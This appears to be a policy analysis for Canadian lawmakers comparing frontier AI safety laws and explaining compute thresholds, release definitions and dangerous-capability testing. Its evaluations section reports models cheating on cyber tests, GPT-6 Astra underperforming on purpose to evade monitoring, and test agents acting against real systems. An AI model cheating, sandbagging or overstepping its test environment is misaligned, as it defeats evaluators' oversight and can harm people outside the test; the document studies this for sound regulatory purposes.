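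As of December 2026, New York's RAISE Act is law but doesn't bind anyone until it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. She wrote in a memo that the version they had passed would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act closely follows California's law. The amendments also replaced a definition of large developers based on training compute with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.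 The threshold is US$500 million, the same as California's.

New York's law still differs from California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost them US$3 million. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and share enforcement with the attorney general. The department can write further rules, so the requirements could become stricter without another vote. A Canadian bill could give a regulator the same power, which would be useful because the best available test may be out of date within a year.

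Both state legislatures originally voted for a real condition on release, but the governors blocked it. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban, but the rewrite removed it.

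### Whether Washington has overridden the states

President Trump has tried to get rid of state AI laws, but as of December 2026 both SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" (Gibson Dunn, 2025). Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that the administration had to go to court because an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress, which can, had not passed a general AI law. Manatt thought SB 53 would likely be challenged on the theory that making a company publish certain statements violates its freedom of speech.

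A lawsuit can weaken a state law before any judge has ruled on it. The US Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, which is about discrimination rather than catastrophe. Colorado then agreed not to enforce the Act against xAI until the court decided on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. California could come under similar pressure.

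Members of Congress have also proposed replacing the state laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a June draft from members of both parties. In July, some of its content became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The dispute continued at the end of November, when a privacy group argued that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

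The US federal government has a voluntary scheme for getting early access to models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directed agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough to count as "covered". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

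The US scheme gives the government access to a model thirty days before anyone else, which is more than a European regulator can count on. But a company can decline, the scheme covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons, and nobody has to tell Canada the results. The White House finished the details in August but had not published them as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so Canadian drafters can't copy them.

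### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on January 22, 2026. Most of it is about promoting the industry, labelling AI-generated content, and "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. One article covers the largest models, defined by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and some further conditions. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The Act doesn't require them to finish any of this before release.

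If a developer breaks these rules, the ministry can order it to stop or correct the violation. Ignoring such an order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $30,000, though the government has said it will hold off on fines for at least the first year. OpenAI seems unlikely to change a release date over that amount. The requirement that large foreign companies appoint a representative in South Korea may be a more useful model for Canada, because it gives the ministry somebody to deal with. The EU has a similar rule.

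### The Seoul and Paris promises

The safety frameworks that these laws require were voluntary at first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Cohere, OpenAI, Google and Meta, each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company was to state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

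Cohere and most of the leading American companies published frameworks, but several signatories missed the deadline and faced no consequences. The promise not to release was still stronger than anything in SB 53. Its main weakness was that each company set its own limit and judged whether its own models had crossed it.

Canada signed a newer set of promises, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on November 9, 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies and was still open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, with Britain and Japan among the additions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere are on both lists. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google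 and Meta did not sign.

Under the declaration, developers commit to disclosing what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to being able to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models before release could sign the declaration without changing that practice. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk.

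Another passage, which could matter more to Canada, commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with independent evaluation and under those authorities' oversight. Canada has neither set such standards for frontier models nor named an authority to oversee them, so this commitment has very little to apply to there. If Parliament set standards, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would find it awkward to object because they have promised to comply. Governments that signed also committed to giving whistleblowers a confidential way to report systemic risks, and Ottawa could do that without waiting for a general AI law.

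### The rules side by side

| Regime | Status, December 2026 | What must exist by release | Who sees it | Largest penalty | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Notice to the Commission, tests and risk assessment; under the Code, also a framework, a report and usually outside testing | The AI Office; the public may get summaries | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No approval step, but the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
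| California, SB 53 | In force | Published framework and transparency report | The public; the state also gets incident reports and summaries of internal risks | US$1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law, but starts January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public and the Department of Financial Services | US$1 million, or US$3 million for a repeat | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force; fines on hold | Risk assessment and incident system, with no deadline tied to release | The science ministry | 30 million won | The ministry can order a company to stop a violation |
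| US executive order of June 2026 | In effect, voluntary | Nothing; companies may offer up to 30 days' access | Federal agencies | None | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Published framework with risk limits | The public | None | Only the company |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Voluntary | Disclosure of abilities and known risks; outside testing "where appropriate" | Not specified | None | Only the company |

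The four laws overlap enough to give Canada a starting point. All of them require a risk assessment and some way of dealing with serious incidents. The two American laws also require developers to publish a framework, and the Code requires one in a less public form. Canada could require the same documents at little extra cost to large developers, which already have to write them for other governments. Canadian officials can already read what companies publish in California, but companies may remove trade secrets and security details first. A Canadian law could entitle officials to the full text.

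Copying California's rules might also be safer for trade than copying the EU's. Kwan warned that rules like the EU's could provoke American retaliation, and American companies would find it harder to describe a duty they already have at home as an attack on them. The Trump administration is hostile to California's law too, though, so this offers limited protection.

Rules that call for outside testing are much rarer than rules that call for documentation. Only the EU's Code normally calls for outside testing, with two exceptions, while California and New York require a company to disclose how much it used outside testers. In all four places, a developer can set a generous limit for itself, truthfully report that its model falls just under that limit, and release the model the same day. The European Commission could then intervene, but California and New York officials could only check whether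 the company had kept its commitments.

China comes closer to requiring approval. Since 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, and in practice they wait for clearance. The review is largely about political content, so few Canadians would want to copy its tests. But the system shows that a government can make AI companies wait, and Chinese companies have kept releasing competitive models under it.

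Canadian drafters looking for a condition on release that a democratic legislature has voted for would have to go back to SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act. Even those bills would have let the developer decide first whether the risk was unreasonable. The attorney general could have disputed that decision in court, quite possibly after the model was released.

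## Deciding which models and releases are covered

A law that requires tests before release has to specify which models need them. Developers publish far more models than anyone could test thoroughly, and most are small, specialised or only slightly different from older models. Legislators therefore choose a trigger, a fact that a developer can easily establish and that brings a model under the law. The main triggers are the amount of computing used to train the model, its measured abilities, the developer's revenue and the number of users.

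### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually a bit shorter than a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate counts only these active parameters.

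Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25, operations. This is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that California and South Korea use.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, at almost no cost. A small Canadian company training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would use 8.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold of 10^25, and could end its assessment there. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for US$2 an hour, a final training run that reaches the threshold costs about US$14 million. A well-funded startup could afford that, but no developer would spend that much by accident.

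David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to the threshold of 10^25 FLOPs in a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress. He wrote in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November he put the leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. His concern about startups is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on what the law requires of companies that exceed the threshold.

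A compute threshold also misses some capable models. The formula covers only the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning (training with rewards) can add a good deal of compute. California's SB 53 counts that stage and later modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But a model can also do better when given more computing time per question after training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold accounts for this. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this could keep a similarly capable model under the threshold.

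### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. The paper combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, then uses three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much ability extra compute adds when the method stays the same. Frontier models improved more than extra compute alone would explain, and the paper attributes the rest to better methods.

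Matching the example model's abilities a year later would then take only 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. The sixfold figure is quite uncertain. Estimates varied widely across the three LLaMA families, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed now | After one year | After two years |
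|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 4.8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 4.8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could match the example model for less than 10^25 operations within two years.

Some frontier models are already below the higher threshold. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan should know these figures. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that "most" allows for exceptions, and guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more.

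Kaplan's disclosure shows a weakness in laws that set their threshold at 10^26. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new model above that number, so Anthropic could have released some of the year's best models without one. It would still need a safety framework under California law if any of its models had exceeded 10^26. A company that kept every model below 10^26 would have no obligations under SB 53, however capable the models were. South Korea's rules for the largest models would not cover them either. The lower European threshold works better for now. A threshold near Sacks's 10^27 would exempt most of the models Anthropic released this year.

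Sacks and his opponents seem to want the threshold for different purposes. If the law is meant to cover whichever companies are in the lead, the threshold should rise as they spend more. If it is meant to cover models that can help someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because the pathogen is just as dangerous when the help comes from a cheaper model. A minimum based on severe harm therefore needs a falling threshold. *The Closing Window* points out that the threshold can't fall forever, because compute rules would stop working if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

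Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree on limits based partly on it. Unlike compute, loss reflects better methods. But it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what makes models useful and dangerous, so loss alone would be a poor trigger.

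### Ability, revenue and users

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, regardless of how little it cost to build. Some developers already name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and use weapons of mass destruction. A law could use the same abilities as its trigger.

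A trigger is supposed to spare most developers expensive testing, but measuring such abilities requires that testing. Few Canadian startups employ anyone who could test whether a model can help with bioweapons. The funder Open Philanthropy has also warned that capability tests are not improving fast enough for the rules that rely on them.

Scoring a model on general benchmarks takes fewer resources, with a small company needing some computer time and a few days of staff work, but a fixed score soon stops being informative. On MMLU, once the standard general-knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Understanding AI reports that companies have since stopped publishing MMLU results because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and scores have little room to rise. A combined scale like the one Ho and colleagues built can add new tests as old ones stop being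 useful. However, it still reduces a model to one number, so it could miss a model that is excellent at virology but has a modest overall score.

Revenue is the easiest trigger to check. SB 53's revenue threshold is now US$500 million, but was US$100 million in an earlier version. The aim, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, was to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Either threshold would exempt nearly every Canadian AI company. Both would also exempt a well-funded company with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, an American developer that raised billions of dollars before it had a product. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

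Spending is a better guide than sales to which developers should be covered. A Michigan bill would cover any developer that spent at least US$100 million in the past year and US$5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. But as training becomes more efficient, capable models can fall below a spending threshold, just as they can fall below a compute threshold. Company size is a reasonable basis for lighter paperwork but not for skipping a weapons test, since a pathogen made with a small company's model is no less deadly.

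The number of users matters most for harms that grow with the audience, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm. European officials can consider it when they decide whether a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. But developers can only forecast the number of users before a model's first release, and nobody can count the users of an open-weight model. A user threshold would also not have covered Claude Mythos, which went to only a few organizations in April. Counting users would cost a small Canadian company almost nothing, but a popular app could push the company over the threshold even if it had built nothing dangerous.

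### What counts as a release

For models that meet the trigger, the law has to define what counts as a release. A workable definition is that a developer releases a model in Canada when it lets anyone outside the company use the model or download its weights, and people in Canada are among those it serves. Six kinds of cases test this definition.

Developers upgrade their models constantly, and repeating every test after each small change would be wasteful. But many small changes can add up to a new model. A developer should therefore track the total training since its last full assessment, and repeat the tests when the model gains a significant ability, even if the extra training cost little. New tools can also count as an upgrade. For example, a model that could previously only write code should be reassessed if it can now run that code on other people's computers.

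It is harder to decide when a model modified by an outsider should be covered. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned model (one trained further) only if the extra training passed a compute threshold and cost more than US$10 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. European guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original compute. Both rules protect small companies, but they would miss most dangerous modifications, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. A better rule would cover anyone who releases a version of a covered model after deliberately removing its safeguards or adding to its dangerous abilities. It would not cover, for example, a Winnipeg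 company that trains a model to write insurance letters.

The definition of release should depend on whom the developer serves, because otherwise companies could avoid the law by choosing where to put their servers. A model that runs on servers in Virginia counts as released in Canada if its developer accepts Canadian customers. If the developer blocks them and a few people get around the block, it hasn't released the model in Canada in any useful sense. Making a foreign company comply is a separate problem.

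A release to chosen partners should count as well. Partners can misuse a model or lose control of it, and some of them run banks or power grids. The law could allow a lighter assessment while the group is small and the developer knows everyone in it, with the full requirements due before wider release. It should exempt access given to outside testers solely to evaluate the model, so that companies can hire them to run the required tests.

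An open-weight model is released when its developer first uploads the weights, wherever the website is hosted, because Canadians can download them within minutes. The duty should fall on the developer, since it would make little sense to prosecute everyone who downloads a copy or to restart the process each time someone reposts the same file.

A Canadian company that builds a product on someone else's model should not have to repeat the developer's weapons tests, because it usually has neither the access nor the money to do so. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their duties on developers alone, whereas SB 1047 would also have put some on companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The difficult case is a Canadian company that hosts an open-weight model from a developer that never complied. A regulator could publish a list of models that have met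 the requirements, which a small company could check in minutes. A host that offered a covered model not on the list would be responsible for it. The drawback is that this would keep some free foreign models out of Canadian products.

### Use inside the company

Internal deployment falls outside this definition of release, so the law has to deal with it separately. Under SB 53, a company can become a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, so the state doesn't have to wait for a finished product. *Beyond Training* cites a reading of the EU's AI Act under which the Act also covers internal use, with only narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out in detail how its duties would apply.

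California may go further. In November 2026, a report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommended independent safety testing through training, development and deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are not yet law.

Canada could define internal deployment as beginning when employees outside the testing team start using a model for ordinary work, or when the model can act on company systems without a person approving each step. Before then, the developer should secure the weights, run a first set of tests and notify the regulator. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some information this notice could include, covering how much of a company's AI research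 is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

A public version of that information may not be enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That concern is reasonable, and it is a good reason to give a regulator confidential access.

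The federal government could enforce a rule on internal use directly against a developer in Toronto. It could require a developer in San Francisco to submit records from the period of internal use before releasing the model in Canada. Those records would arrive too late to prevent an accident during that period, and a company that never released the model in Canada wouldn't have to submit them.

### A two-stage trigger

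None of these triggers is both easy to apply and accurate, so it makes sense to use two in sequence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute and capability thresholds serve different purposes and can't replace each other. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a proposed California ballot initiative would similarly have covered companies above a certain size whose systems also exceeded a capability threshold set by a new commission.

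In Canada, the first stage could be a short declaration. A general-purpose model would move to the second stage if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total, or if its developer fine-tuned or distilled it from a covered model in a way that could add dangerous abilities or weaken its safeguards. The regulator could also move a model below the threshold to the second stage if there were signs that it was unusually capable.

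The second stage would be a capability screen, a short set of standard tests of whether the model can help with weapons or hacking, or act without supervision. The developer would have to give the model good tools and plenty of computing time, since a model that does poorly on a quick attempt may do well on a long one. The developer could release a low-scoring model once the regulator had the results, but a higher score would trigger the full requirements. The pass mark should be strict, because a false alarm would mean some weeks of further testing, while a miss could put a dangerous model on the market.

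The threshold in the first stage would need frequent changes, so the regulator should be able to make them without new legislation. California's technology department must review its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only make recommendations to legislators, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Waiting for legislators to act would be too slow for Canada. Bill C-27 spent about two and a half years in Parliament without passing. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, it would fall roughly 90-fold in that time.

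Lowering the threshold would bring in smaller companies. If the regulator cut it sixfold each year, 10^25 would become about 2.8 × 10^23 after two years. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens, which a startup can afford to build, would then need the screen. The Canadian AI Safety Institute could run the screen free for small developers, which would answer much of Sacks's objection.

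The screen is the weaker stage. A company that screens its own model has a reason not to try very hard, and some models may hide what they can do. People may also find ways to draw more capability from a model months after it has passed. The filter could miss a model that has one dangerous skill but was trained with too little compute to reach any threshold. The regulator could call that model in, but only if somebody noticed it before release.

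## Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give serious help with severe harm, such as a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The screen in the two-stage trigger is a short version of this evaluation. In a full evaluation, testers name the harm, decide how much help would be unacceptable, choose tasks, draw out the model's best performance, compare it with a baseline, and decide whether the model has crossed the limit. Carelessness at any step can make a dangerous model look safe.

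Proposals for mandatory testing most often cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research done by AI. AI research, though not harmful in itself, is included because a model that could do the work of AI researchers might help produce more capable models faster than companies or governments could check them.

### Naming the harm and setting the limit

A limit on "help with weapons" is too broad to test, because even a chemistry textbook provides some. A usable limit specifies who gets the help, what they could do with it, and what they could have done without it.

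Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 applies two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it to replace one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

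The word "significantly" is open to interpretation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which came mainly from Amazon, defines this kind of wording in terms a tester can measure. It defines a non-expert in biology as someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has not finished a degree in the field. The attack must aim at 100 or more casualties. The model provides "material uplift" if people plan significantly better with it than with public tools alone. A regulator might prefer other numbers, but someone has to set them before testing begins so that the developer cannot pick them after seeing the results.

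The limits for hacking and AI research work differently. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. This limit depends on what the model can do alone, so it needs no comparison with unaided people. For AI research, Anthropic considers whether AI has doubled the company's rate of progress for a sustained period, and whether the model is close to replacing its researchers.

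### Choosing the tasks

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. Anthropic uses one called the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems that virologists meet in the lab. Experts averaged about 22% on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. A developer can run such a test on every new model and compare the scores. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that an untrained person could get it from the model and use it.

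Question sets also become less reliable over time because their answers end up in training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI was worried about this kind of contamination, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

Long agent tasks, in which the model gets tools and a goal and works alone for hours, come closer to real work. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. To test hacking skills, testers build a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into.

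The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, published results from its hardest cyber range on December 1. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) states that the range has no deliberately planted way in, unlike an easier one that a model first completed in April. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had spent five months building the range and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

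Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out two limits to its result: no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Even so, an agent task is strong evidence about hacking, because real attackers also work through a computer. It is weaker evidence about biology, where somebody still has to do the lab work.

The remaining design is a controlled study of people, often called an uplift study. One group uses the model and another uses ordinary internet search, and the difference in their results measures how much the model helps. These studies are slow and expensive. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a study for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan.

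### Drawing out the model's best performance

Elicitation is the effort testers make to find the most a model can do. If they make too little effort, a model may score low on a capability it has.

Refusals are the most obvious problem. A model that declines every question about weapons will score close to zero, even if it could answer them. People can get around refusals or train them away, so testers need a version without safeguards. If the model is hosted, only its developer can supply one. Anthropic used an earlier version without safeguards for much of its biology testing because refusals were lowering the scores, though even that version occasionally refused.

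Testers also have to give models enough time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the British range took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost US$168. With a five-hour limit, the institute would have recorded no successes in 12 runs instead of 12, and could truthfully have reported that the model failed to break in. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median of 42.6 hours, so a 40-hour limit would have turned at least six of its 11 successes into failures.

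Anthropic has faced a similar complaint about one of its biology tests. It gave Mythos 5.1 a budget of one million tokens, worth about US$50, for a task on which human participants could spend two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the humans had two to ten times as many resources as the model. The review suggests testing the model at several budgets and publishing how the score changes, which would be a good requirement for a regulation. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the testers haven't found the model's limit.

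Models can also inflate their own test scores by cheating, or lower them by deliberately underperforming. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK institute tested for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

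Realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests this year after agents with internet access acted against real people and systems. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A law that requires testers to try hard to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities should also require secure test environments, because otherwise the tests will cause some of the incidents the law is meant to prevent.

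### Comparing with a baseline

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little lab experience in a real laboratory over eight weeks, using tasks that modelled the stages of producing a virus. About half had only internet access, and the rest also had leading AI models with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

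In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices who used AI models from around mid-2025 were about four times as accurate as those with internet search alone. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

Models of that period seem to have helped novices a great deal with knowledge and much less with lab work. But the laboratory trial can't rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances of success. So few people finished in either group that the margin of error on the AI group's success rate ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The people with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old.

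A regulation should address study size directly, because a small study can easily miss a dangerous increase in what novices can do. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with ordinary search, and the law treats a rise to 10% as unacceptable. By the standard formula, a study needs about 340 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise (at the usual 5% significance level, testing only for an increase). The largest public trial of this kind, by Hong and colleagues, had fewer than a quarter of that number. Anthropic's trial, with groups of 8 to 10, could have detected only a very large effect.

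If a model passes whenever a study finds no significant difference, developers will have a reason to run small studies. The regulation should instead require the developer to show that an increase as large as the limit is unlikely, which a small study can't do.

Testing people on written plans is cheaper than testing them in a laboratory. Gupta and colleagues had non-experts write attack plans. One group had the model from the start, one never had it, and one got it on the second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's in quality, but the study confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological weapons. Grading the model's answers alone would have made it look dangerous in more areas than testing it with people did.

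Tests with novices can also understate the risk. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. A more practised attacker might get more out of the models than those novices did.

The baseline must also stay fixed, so Canada should define it as ordinary internet search without AI. If "public tools" included the AI models already available, each new model could pass by being only slightly more capable than the last, and these small increases could add up to a very large one. Powerful tools become public quickly. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models perform about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

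Researchers have begun to use the same kind of study design to test hacking. *Beyond Automation (2026)* describes a study of 40 people, matched by their experience of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and then randomly assigned to work with or without an AI agent. Working alone, the agent failed to get into any internal machine. That result came out in November, the same month that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British range on every attempt. The agent used a different model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and attacked a different network, so a developer can't rely on a negative result from someone else's test.

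### Reaching a decision

Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-1 threshold, so it treats the model as though it does and applies the matching safeguards. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and a regulation could require it.

CB-2 was harder to decide. Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could offer). Two of the three chemistry experts considered its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2. In a separate exercise on a crop disease, plant specialists and general microbiologists both had the model and an expert in using it, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. This suggests that the model can close much of the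 gap in expertise between them.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor judgement. In June it had called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 agreed with the conclusion but objected that the conclusion rested on very few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that no third party had checked it. When three people disagree widely, the result depends heavily on whom the company invited.

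The disagreement about hacking is over what counts as a "hardened" target. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and devices. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but none at the hardest level. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." OpenAI decided that the model had reached its Critical level, which concerns hardened targets, partly because it had broken out of a well-defended web browser and run commands on the computer. The British institute later said that its results supported OpenAI's view. Irregular and OpenAI could both be right, because neither uses an agreed list of the defences that make a target hardened.

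AI research is the hardest of the three to judge. In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had 10 business days to run its own tests, such as a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Later that month, METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

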